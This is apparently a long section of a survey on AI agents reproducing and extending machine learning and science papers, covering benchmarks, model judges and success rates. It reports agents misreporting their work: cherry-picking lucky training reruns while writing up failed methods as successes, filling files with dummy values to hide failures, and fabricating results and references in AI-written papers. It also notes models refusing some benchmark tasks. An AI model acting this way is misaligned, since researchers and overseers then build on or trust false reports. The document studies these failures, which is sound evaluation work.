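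### Credit for code that never ran

Code-Dev depends on a judge being able to recognise correct code by reading it. If a judge could do this perfectly, code items would be sufficient, because correct code would produce the right results when run. But Starace and colleagues write that, in practice, nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it. They call Code-Dev a "preliminary noisy indication" of performance on the full test.

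Their data support that caution. Across o1's attempts, the correlation between Code-Dev and full scores was 0.48, so one score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other (0.48² ≈ 0.23). This correlation comes from a single model that rarely got its experiments to run, and it may not hold for the agents of 2026, which are much better at running and repairing code. A Code-Dev score of 93% shows that a model can write nearly all the code a paper calls for, but not how many of the paper's results that code would reproduce.

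### The same attempt under other rules

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method beats an older one by two percentage points on each of two datasets. An agent implements both methods correctly and runs them on the first dataset, where the gap is only 0.3 points. The script crashes before it reaches the second dataset. The rubric below is also invented.

| Item | Kind | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
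| New method implemented | Code | 2 | 1 |
| Older method implemented | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation implemented | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Both methods run on dataset A | Execution | 2 | 1 |
| Both methods run on dataset B | Execution | 2 | 0 |
| Two-point gap on dataset A | Result | 1 | 0 |
| Two-point gap on dataset B | Result | 1 | 0 |

The items that passed have a total weight of 6 out of 10, so the rubric score is 60%. Code-Dev would count only the top three rows and give 100%. If the grader requires every item to pass, the attempt fails. It also fails if the grader checks the paper's claims one by one, since the agent confirmed neither of them.

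Unit tests would probably give this agent a perfect score too. Researchers remove a function from a working repository, ask the model to write it again from the paper, and use the tests to compare the new function with the original. AutoExperiment removes up to five functions from the repositories of four papers, as Salunkhe and colleagues describe. In SciReplicate-Bench and LMR-Bench, models also fill in missing research code, and *NatureBench* (2026) lists LMR-Bench and AutoExperiment among the tests that turn papers into executable tasks.

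Unit tests cost little to run, give the same answer every time, and don't rely on a judge that could be persuaded. But the model can learn a lot from the surrounding code, including what the function receives and must return. The model also doesn't have to design the experiment, find the data or decide what to run. And because the tests treat the original code as correct, a model that follows the paper exactly can fail if that code differs from the paper, as in the mismatches that Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected.

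Automatic checks can also penalize a trivial mistake as heavily as a scientific error. In *BixBench3* (2026), a test of computational biology, Claude Opus 5 came seventh with a score of 0.406, largely because it saved its output in the wrong format on three tasks. Without those tasks it would have come second with 0.455, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher could fix such files in minutes, but a program reading them automatically could not use them.

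All-or-nothing grading becomes much harsher as the number of items grows. If an agent passes each of *n* items with probability *p*, and failures are independent, it passes them all with probability *p*^*n*. The average PaperBench rubric has 416 items, so an agent with a 99% chance of passing each item would pass every item on a paper only about 1.5% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so perfect scores are more common than this, but the effect is visible even with few items. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) had agents rerun the code of 54 papers, with about four tasks per paper. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right but only 78.0% of the papers, close to the 76% that the formula gives for four tasks.

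Whether to require full success or give partial credit depends on the purpose of the grade. Partial credit is better for reinforcement learning on hard papers, where every attempt may score zero under a full-success rule, because it still separates better attempts from worse ones. But a score of 60% is of little use to someone deciding whether to build on a finding, because they can't tell from it whether the finding held up.

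### Checking one claim

Judging a single claim answers that question more directly, without hundreds of items. Before any agent started, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one target result for each paper, taken from the least demanding experiment that still supports the paper's central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting a model that connects images with text, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. The agent has to reach that accuracy, within a set tolerance, in an experiment it runs itself.

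The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, treats the agent's report as unverified. It traces every number back to the run that produced it and checks that the run used the right method, data and scale. If the records leave doubt, it can recalculate the result from the saved outputs, but it doesn't run the experiment again. It then gives a score from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as reproduced. It gives a zero if a number was copied from the paper or written directly into the code.

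This approach handles a matching number from a wrong method better than PaperBench's result items do, because the judge considers both the number and how it was produced. Faithful attempts that miss the paper's number are still a problem, since they fall short of "reproduced" whatever the reason. The verdict also covers only one claim, in the version that takes the fewest resources to test. Raff's standard for human reimplementation requires reproducing at least three quarters of a paper's claims, which covers more of the paper but takes far more work.

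### How often model judges are wrong

Both benchmarks depend on a model judge because people grade too slowly. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about 12 hours to grade one submission. That costs $1,200 at $100 an hour, compared with $66 for their o3-mini judge.

To find out what they lost by this, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the judges' marks with their own. They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that were right) and recall (the share of true passes that the judge found):

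F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

They averaged the measure so that passes and fails both counted. Random marking scored 0.49.

| Judge | All items | Code | Execution | Results | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

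The better judges were most reliable on results, where they mostly compare outputs with the paper, and least reliable on code. Code-Dev keeps only the code items, so the choice of judge matters more there. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) nevertheless used GPT-4o-mini as its Code-Dev judge, which scored only 0.59 on code items.

Errors don't simply cancel out. Let *s* be the true share of items that should pass, *m* the share of those that the judge wrongly rejects, and *f* the share of faulty items that it wrongly accepts. If all items have equal weight, the measured score is on average

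*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

When *m* and *f* are both 15%, the judge scores weak agents too high and strong agents too low. An agent that deserves 10% gets 22%, and one that deserves 90% gets 78%.

The same formula can be applied to the 93% in Qwen's table. If the judge never rejected correct code, it would have to accept 65% of the faulty items to turn a true score of 80% into 93%, and 88% of them to turn o1's old score of 43% into 93%. A lenient judge could therefore account for several points, but is unlikely to account for most of the rise since 2025.

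Salunkhe and colleagues checked their judge on a larger scale by having three people grade all 396 attempts that had started, one person per attempt, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's "reproduced" verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82. If its precision and recall were about equal, the human graders would have rejected roughly 13 of the 73 reproductions it confirmed and accepted about as many that it rejected. These errors would roughly cancel in the total, which is tolerable for comparing agents, but it would be risky to rely on individual verdicts when deciding which results to build on.

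## How often agents reproduce published results

In 2026, coding agents often reproduced part of a paper but rarely all of it. In an open challenge on ICML papers, agents fully reproduced 12% of the papers they examined. In a test based on scientific simulations, the best model fully reproduced the results in 14% of its tasks.

These rates are low, but earlier models scored far lower. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research question from a published paper and some incomplete starter code, and the agents had to design the experiment, run it and analyse the results. These earlier models got 0.5% of the experiments completely right.

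### The ICML 2026 challenge

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers accepted at ICML. Participants published logbooks, each a public record of an agent's code, runs and results for one paper. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks, which covered 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. A model judge assessed them:

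- 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim.
- 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced.
- 23% had at least one claim that an agent falsified or contested.
- 242 papers drew conflicting results from independent teams.

One verified claim is an easy standard to meet, because papers averaged about 16 claims each. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of unsupported claims, independently of one another, 56% of papers (1 − 0.95¹⁶) would have a verified claim even if none of their claims were supported. Real errors cluster within papers, which would lower that figure. The 266 full reproductions are still much better evidence, since a lenient judge would have to be wrong about many claims in the same paper to count it as fully reproduced by mistake.

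Most participants also had little computing power. Hugging Face offered $20 of credit to each of the first 750 people who joined, according to its *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, ran its own test of ICML papers. It puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the conference's top papers at about $8,900, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026).

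Hugging Face's guide for agents allowed a "toy" version of an experiment when the real one was unavailable or infeasible, if the agent labelled it a toy. An agent could also replace the paper's language model with a similar open one, without using that label, if the original model was not the paper's own contribution.

Some toy-scale reproductions tested little of the paper. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tried to reproduce a method for running language models on very long texts. The experiment gave Claude Haiku 4.5 two tries at each of ten mathematics problems and never used the paper's method. The logbook lists this as two toy-scale results.

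Small-scale tests can wrongly reject a claim or wrongly support it. A method that helps only large models will look useless in a small test, and a claim that fails only in long runs will look true in a short one. Abid mentions counterexamples that short experiments missed. Many other claims stayed inconclusive because the test was too small or the materials were missing, so the other 88% of papers are not necessarily unsound.

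The scoring rewarded quantity. A verified or falsified claim earned two points, a toy result one and an inconclusive result none, according to a commenter who recounted the leaderboard under a post by ProCreations, the participant in second place. The top two participants had published 363 and 352 logbooks in 19 days, or about 19 a day each. Nobody can repeat 19 machine learning papers a day at full scale, but some claims can be checked without an experiment. *Falsification logbook*, published under ProCreations's account, rejects six claims from one paper by redoing the paper's arithmetic. One of these claims is that scores on one group of tasks fall by 45% as the tasks get harder, but the paper's own data give 35%. The correction is useful and took a few seconds of computing, but it doesn't test whether the experiment would give the same result again.

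The same commenter found that one model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook, and that 405 claims had been verified by some agents and falsified by others. One mathematical result was supposed to hold up to and including the value 2/3. One agent tested 2/3 and found that the result failed there. Another tested four smaller values and dismissed a near miss at 0.66 as slow convergence, and the judge marked the claim as verified. The judge had assessed the evidence in each logbook, as its instructions required, so the commenter concluded that its verdicts describe the logbooks rather than the papers.

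People checked only part of this work. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) promised a human review of the winning entries, and Abid describes further reviews that overturned some of the falsifications. Others held up. In these, agents had found a flawed theorem about robustness, code that trained on a different loss from the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, which are filler that makes texts equal in length. Several authors confirmed findings and began corrections. The challenge was therefore useful for finding errors, but its percentages are a poor estimate of how often agents can reproduce a paper.

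### PaperBenchX

A better-controlled test, *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), came from the company UniPat AI in October 2026. Experts prepared 93 tasks, each built around one claim from a different paper. The expert preparing a task first reproduced the claim privately to make sure that the software and data worked and that the job fitted the time limit, so an agent's failure can't be blamed on a missing dataset. Two other experts then reviewed the task. The whole process took about ten hours of expert work per task.

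The papers come from electromagnetics, photonics (the engineering of light), chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. Eight of the twelve research areas concern radio waves or light, so the overall score reflects performance on antennas and optical devices more than on science in general. Agents must use the field's own software, such as Ansys HFSS, which simulates antennas. They receive the paper and a description of what to deliver. The time limit ranges from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7.

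When an agent finishes, the grader deletes its results, puts only its code in a fresh copy of the environment and reruns it without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol then scores only the regenerated results against a hidden rubric, helped by automatic checks of things like units and tolerances. A task counts as fully reproduced if these results earn more than 90% of the rubric's weight.

| Model | Tasks fully reproduced | Average score | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
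|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 of 93 (14.0%) | 59.1% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 (12.9%) | 58.2% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 (11.8%) | 58.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 (9.7%) | 55.1% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 7 (7.5%) | 49.2% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
| HY3 | 2 (2.2%) | 27.5% | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

The order of the top models means little, because 13 successes in 93 tasks give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 22%, and the next three models' scores fall well within it. Fable 5.1 also refused 11 tasks and Fable 5 refused 13, and the older Claude Opus 5 took over those tasks.

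Of the 93 tasks, 71 were too hard for any of the ten models tested to reproduce fully. Average scores ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

Most problems arose during validation, where the agent has to process its output and show that it supports the paper's claim. A simulation can run without errors and still describe the wrong object. In 304 attempts, the agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of these (17%) were full reproductions.

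*复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”* (黄, 2026), a Chinese article about the test, describes two such cases. GPT-6 Astra had to simulate eight small antennas inside a phone. It wrote a crucial dimension into its settings file but never applied it to the simulated structure, so the simulation ran properly but modeled the wrong antenna. On another task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash corrected the direction of a port after its last full run and didn't rerun the whole workflow. It had also left a square out of a formula, and it scored zero for validation and 13.2% overall.

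Agents that took more turns didn't reliably score higher. Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns per task and GPT-6 Astra averaged 349, but their scores were nearly the same. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 373 and scored 45%. Wu, Tu and colleagues suggest that early decisions matter more, because an agent that sets up the wrong experiment can spend hours running it. The antenna cases fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by giving agents a correct setup to start from.

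### Biology from raw data

In *BixBench3*, the agent receives a study's research question, its raw data and instructions on which methods and settings to use, but not the results. It must produce the study's data files, such as a table of which genes are more active in one group of animals than in another. The test covers 20 studies and 138 files, and the raw data averages 67 gigabytes per study.

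A program compares each file with the published one. For a table of gene activity, it scores how well the rows match, how well the columns match and how closely the numbers agree, each up to a maximum of 1. It then multiplies the three scores. The file passes if the result is at least 0.80, so a file that scores 0.92 on all three fails with 0.78.

The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 48%, followed by Kimi K3 with 47%. The pass mark may make these scores too low. Experts rated 25 files, and the team set the pass mark at 0.80 because that was the average score of the files whose main meaning the experts considered intact. Unless those files all had the same score, some of them must have scored below 0.80 and failed.

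Scores fell most sharply with dataset size, from an average of 37% on studies with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data to 10% on those with more than 100. Models also did badly on long chains of analysis, and the team suggests that early errors accumulate. Accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, because files made directly from the raw data passed less often (30%) than files one step further on (44%). The rate fell to 24% only after three or more steps.

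An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The agents already had the method, so a pass shows that they can carry out an analysis plan, but not that they can work one out from a paper.

### Rerunning the authors' code

SAI's test suggests that agents often fail to confirm most of a paper's claims even with the authors' code, which ought to help because it settles details that the paper leaves out. SAI chose all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had accepted as oral presentations, the top 0.7% of submissions. Its system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper claim by claim. 机器之心 reports that the system completed 105 reproductions. Only 34 of them confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims, and only 8 confirmed more than 80%.

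These numbers depend partly on how well SAI's agent repaired broken software and how much computing SAI could afford, though the article treats them as a judgment of the papers. For 17 papers, a full reproduction was estimated to cost more than $100,000 each. Some of the problems were certainly the authors' responsibility, including missing files, incomplete instructions and code that wouldn't run.

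Economics offers a much larger sample. Several of its journals have long required authors to publish a replication package, the files needed to repeat an article's calculations. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a language model to 4,452 packages from five leading journals. The model flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices for 3,460 of the packages (78%).

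A discrepancy is a mismatch between the repeated calculation and the published finding. It doesn't mean that the article's conclusion is wrong, and the total doesn't separate a slip in an appendix table from an error in the main result. The share of articles with a discrepancy can also be high when mismatches are rare. If an article reports 150 numbers and each has a 1% chance of not matching, the chance of at least one mismatch is

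1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

The 150 and the 1% are invented, but they show why the economics result is compatible with Claude Code's much better record on social science papers. The social science test had only about four tasks per paper, while the economics workflow could flag any finding in an article or its appendix. The economics count is also provisional because the team was still processing the appendices, and some flags may be the model's mistakes.

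Schwartz and colleagues also examined how fragile the results were. In 963 of the 1,908 articles they tested, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Such a result can reproduce perfectly and still be a poor basis for further work.

### Spotting problems without running the code

An agent that could find problems in a paper's code by reading it, rather than running it, would save a lot of computing. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,553 problems that GitHub users had reported while trying to use the code of 1,149 machine learning papers. An agent received each paper and a copy of its repository, but could not use the internet or run anything. It listed the problems it expected a user to meet, and a model judge compared the first ten with the users' reports.

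By the loosest measure, the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, succeeded on 90% of the ICLR 2026 papers, meaning that it predicted something related to at least one reported problem in each. When every reported problem is counted separately, it found something related for 58% and the exact problem for 25%. A related finding might identify the right evaluation script but the wrong fault in it. This is enough to show a reviewer where to look, but an agent needs the exact fault to repair the code.

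Li, Wei and colleagues also report that the agent raised a false alarm on only 3.5% of the papers they checked. They gave the agent a repository in which the original authors had already fixed a known problem, and counted how often it still reported that problem. This test doesn't measure whether the agent's other findings were real.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent called AuditOwl to check 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers. It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had retrievable code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial.

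So when an audit of this kind reports a problem, the problem is usually real. A clean report is much weaker evidence, because the best models Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested missed more than half of the known mismatches between papers and code. AuditOwl could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of papers, so even a flawless rerun would often leave some results unchecked.

### Why attempts fail

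Some attempts fail through no fault of the agent, because the data, code or model is missing. Only 104 of SAI's 168 papers had public code, and some papers relied on public models that had since been taken offline. A better agent can rewrite missing code, but it can't recreate private data. *PaperBenchX* and *BixBench3* exclude papers whose materials are unavailable, so missing materials hardly affect their scores. *BixBench3* uses "incomplete data" to mean that the agent had all the samples but analysed only some of them.

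Errors in the computing environment, such as a failed package install, a wrong path or a version conflict, are easier to overcome, and a persistent agent can often work around them. In *BixBench3*, a model judge labelled the failures in each attempt, and unresolved setup problems were especially common in the lowest-scoring attempts. An agent can at least tell from a crash that something is wrong. In *ReproRepo*, more than half of the problems that users reported were silent, meaning the code ran but with the wrong setup.

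Quitting early was a major weakness of the models that Starace and colleagues tested on PaperBench in 2025, and agents still do it. In *BixBench3*, the lowest-scoring attempts were twice as likely as attempts in general to stop before all the files existed, either because the agent ran out of time or because it declared the work finished too soon. Repeatedly retrying nearly the same failed command was just as damaging, and none of the 65 attempts in the top-scoring group did this.

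An agent may also finish by making the problem easier. It replaces the required method with a familiar one, shrinks the experiment until the effect disappears, or tests something else, as in the logbook with ten mathematics problems. Simplifying is often reasonable when money is short, but it is a failure if it removes what the claim depends on. The agent's report then looks much like one from a successful run.

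Invented results are the most serious cause, because they can mislead anyone who builds on them. The *BixBench3* judge found agents filling files with dummy values, sometimes to hide a failed analysis. The test by Salunkhe and colleagues suggests that outright copying may be fairly rare. The fresh run in *PaperBenchX*, like the one in PaperBench, exposes a saved answer but not a program that prints a made-up number.

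The phone antenna attempt fits none of these groups, because the agent made a scientific mistake and didn't notice. It had the materials, its software worked, and it finished without inventing anything. Errors like this probably become more visible as agents improve, because an attempt has to get far enough to make them. In *BixBench3*, wrongly configured methods were less common among the worst attempts, most likely because those attempts had broken down earlier. Fixing installation problems and early stopping would therefore raise scores by less than the number of such failures suggests, because some of the rescued attempts would then make scientific mistakes.

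### Why these rates don't fit on one scale

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5% on PaperBench Code-Dev, 48% on *BixBench3* and 9.7% for full reproductions on *PaperBenchX*. The tests differed in the materials provided and in what counted as success.

| Test | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EXP-Bench* | Research question and incomplete code | A complete, correct experiment | 0.5% of experiments |
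| ICML 2026 challenge | Paper, and the authors' code if public | A fully reproduced paper, according to a model judge | 12% of papers |
| SAI | Paper, and the authors' code if public | More than 80% of claims confirmed | 8% of completed reproductions |
| *PaperBenchX* | Paper, task description and working software | More than 90% of the rubric after a fresh run | 14% of tasks |
| *BixBench3* | Raw data and a description of the method | A file close enough to the published one | 48% of files |
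| Schwartz and colleagues | The authors' replication package | No discrepancy flagged | 22% of articles |

Changing only the unit of scoring can reverse which benchmark looks harder. *BixBench3* gives credit for each file, and half of its studies require five or more. If GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 48% chance of getting each of five files right, it would complete the whole study about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵). Even if failures cluster, which would raise that figure, *BixBench3* could easily look harder than *PaperBenchX* if both required complete success. GPT-6 Astra's score on *PaperBenchX* rises from 14% to 59% when partial work counts.

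The amount of code supplied also matters. *From Reproduction to Replication*, which introduced AutoExperiment, varies how many functions are missing from the code. The more are missing, the closer a rerun comes to a reimplementation. The ICML challenge mixed papers with and without code, so its 12% combines easier and harder tasks in unknown proportions. Scores also depend on the harness. *BIABench* (2026) cites a biomedical test in which changing the harness moved scores more than a new generation of models did.

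Comparisons within one test are safer if the gap is large. On *PaperBenchX*, GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead of HY3 but not of Fable 5.1. None of the tests in the table isolates the second step of the self-improvement proposal, in which a model implements machine learning papers that have no code. The full version of PaperBench comes closer, but the recent scores of around 90% are from Code-Dev.

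## Whether agents can produce new findings

An agent that reproduces a paper starts with a question, a method and a result to aim at. In the third step of the self-improvement proposal, an agent has none of these, so it has to choose a question, think of an idea that might answer it and design an experiment to test the idea.

In most tests, the designers make some of these choices for the agent. Agents do much better when someone else has set the question and the measure of success, and they only have to come up with the idea and write the code.

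### Beating a published method

One way to test an agent's ideas is to delete the main contribution from a published paper's code, leave the rest in place, and ask the agent for something better. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 47 tasks this way for *FrontierCS 2*, in fields from databases to robotics, and added an original code-breaking challenge as the 48th. In the paper-based tasks, other parts of the program still call the missing functions, so the agent can see where its code has to go. It may edit only the files that held the deleted code.

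The agent has five hours and no internet access. Each time it submits a change, a grading program runs the code on practice workloads and returns a score. At the end, the agent picks one version, which the program tests on workloads the agent has never seen. To pass, that version must meet a target on every measure and every workload. The targets are based on how well the paper's original code performs. For SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up AI video generation, the new code may take at most 96% of the original's time and must stay close to its image quality.

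Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%) with one attempt at each. The other 11 agents each passed fewer than half, and all 12 failed the same 16 tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that two Gemini 4 models have since passed 26 tasks on a longer leaderboard.

Faisal also writes that the agents rebuild known contributions rather than inventing new ones, but at least one solution, for QuarterPIR, improved on the published method. QuarterPIR is a way to read a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it was. In the published version, every reply includes a check value for each part of the database. The reader needs only one of them, but asking for that one would reveal an earlier lookup. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the whole list with two checksums, an old technique that disk arrays use to recover the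 contents of two failed disks. It works here because the reader already knows the only two places where its values can differ from the server's. According to Faisal, this made each lookup 27% smaller.

Mang and colleagues found this idea only by reading the code. A pass counts the same whether an agent saves a few bytes or a quarter of the total, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher on this task with a far smaller saving. The 58% therefore measures how often the best agent beat the authors' code, and some of those wins came from engineering trade-offs. In a task about a circuit that schedules network packets, Opus 5.5 gained speed by moving counters from memory to faster registers. Its circuit was much larger than some others that passed, but the score did not account for size. It also could not handle problems as big as those the original was designed for.

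The strict pass rule can also hide progress. On SVG-EAR, GPT-6 Astra measured an error that the original method only predicts. It generated every clip faster, and its videos were, on average, closer to the result of the full computation. It still failed because two clips missed the image-quality targets.

The models may have seen the papers' code in training, since many of the papers date from 2024 or earlier and it is public. But on a task like SVG-EAR, a model that can reproduce the original code still has to improve on it by 4%.

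Older models did far worse on a similar test. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) removed the methods from five highlighted 2025 conference papers but kept the simpler methods used for comparison. An agent running GPT-5 tried each task three times and beat the simpler methods in only 1 of the 15 attempts. In that attempt it also beat the paper's own method, which shows that it could sometimes have a good enough idea and carry it out. But the agent was often impatient and overconfident in weak ideas, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

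### Rediscovering a training method

InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, comes closer to what the self-improving loop requires, because the agent has to invent a better way to train language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method with a new one. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

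Neither method came close to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal training time, and counting only changes that the task allowed, it achieved 15%. The method also seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless wrote as if they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. This can make a useless method look good, because runs of the same method differ by chance. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

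Owen and Bye also tested two newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reimplementing SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. Neither fully solved the task. Both had the right idea but struggled to make it work, which is the same difficulty that keeps reproduction rates low.

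This evidence covers only one method and a handful of attempts, and SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success. A human team with the same budget might also have failed to find anything as good. The misleading write-ups are harder to excuse, since the agents could always have reported honestly that an idea had failed.

### Why a clear score helps

Opus 5.5 is newer than Sol and Fable 5, which may explain part of the gap between the two tests. The feedback probably matters too. Both tests give the agent a number to improve, but in *FrontierCS 2* the agent can submit a change and get a score at any time. In InnovationEval, each measurement requires a training run, which takes a lot of compute and gives a noisy result, so the agent can try fewer ideas and learns less from each. The agent also has more options to consider, because a new training method could change almost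 any part of the process, whereas an agent replacing a deleted function knows where to work.

An agent with a quick and reliable score can make progress without much judgement. It changes something, keeps the change if the score rises and tries again, which is called hill-climbing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that hill-climbing does not help an agent choose which hypotheses to consider, decide what evidence would settle a question or recognise that it should start over.

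The results of another system fit this explanation. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports gains over the best human methods on 49 problems from papers that ICML 2026 had highlighted, and reports that these gains grew as the system refined its ideas over several rounds. Those problems also come with an existing result to measure against. But a clear score is not enough. The GPT-5 agent in *ResearchGym* could run the grading script at any time, and it still failed 14 times out of 15.

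### Papers written entirely by AI

Other researchers have given agents whole projects, which often have no single number to improve. The best-known system, Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, comes up with an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the first version, released in 2024, found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts. One manuscript presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although it used more memory.

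The second version got further. In 2025 its developers entered three manuscripts for a workshop at the ICLR conference, and one scored high enough in the first round of review to be accepted. They then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it was much easier to get into than the main conference, but the other two manuscripts still scored too low. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) points out that people also helped by choosing the research area and deciding which outputs to show.

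Fujimura had a coding agent formulate the research question as well, within a broad area, and reported all five runs. Each run produced a complete paper whose results can be recomputed, and AI reviewers placed all five papers at or near workshop level. The system can therefore finish a project without help, but it is less certain that its findings are good, because the reviewers read only the papers.

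Human peer review is not a precise measure either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. Because AI-written papers are cheap to produce, a developer can also submit many and report only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting ten gives a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

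### What the text of a paper hides

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a review changes when the reviewer can see the code. In its test, ResearchArena, three coding agents each wrote 39 papers on topics across computer science. An automatic reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.34 for human papers that ICLR had rejected and 5.59 for those it had accepted, so Claude Code seemed close to ICLR's standard for acceptance.

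That reviewer is poor at telling good papers from bad, however. Human reviewers had put the same accepted and rejected papers 1.52 points apart, while the automatic one put them only 0.25 apart. When other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the scores of all three agents fell, and Claude Code's fell by 0.85. The researchers then checked every paper themselves and judged that none of the 117 was good enough for a leading conference. These are the shares of papers with each fault:

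| Agent | Results or settings that did not match the code or logs | Fabricated references | Too few or too small experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Codex was the most honest and the least ambitious. It planned about 6 experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. An agent that plans only what it can finish has less reason to make up results. Codex's score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it repeated the GPU-heavy topics on faster hardware, so more computing power did not help. The agents were limited by how they designed and carried out experiments.

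*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion, though with older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. It gave six research systems tasks based on eight award-winning papers. Automatic reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 manuscripts they assessed. Three human experts then read each of the ten, and 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

One of the systems, CycleResearcher, does not run experiments. The human reviewers still rated its papers slightly higher than those of the other systems, and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only a third of their reviews of its papers. Even careful readers apparently cannot tell from a manuscript whether a system ran any experiments. Because the tasks came from existing papers, *MLReplicate* is also better evidence about execution and honest reporting than about originality.

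### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed graders. They found two teams whose papers were under submission to NeurIPS 2026 and not yet public, gave an agent the main question of each paper, and had the original authors grade its answer. The agent could not have seen the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same problem. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far those personas can be controlled. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it was trained on.

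The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use, plus GPU time. It did all the engineering, searched the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it could not fix. But the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

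The agent was held back less by a lack of ideas than by giving up on its most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The authors said its first hypotheses resembled their own early ones, and the persona paper got its highest mark, 3 out of 4, for originality. For the question about tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which one author called "a huge leap". In the persona project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

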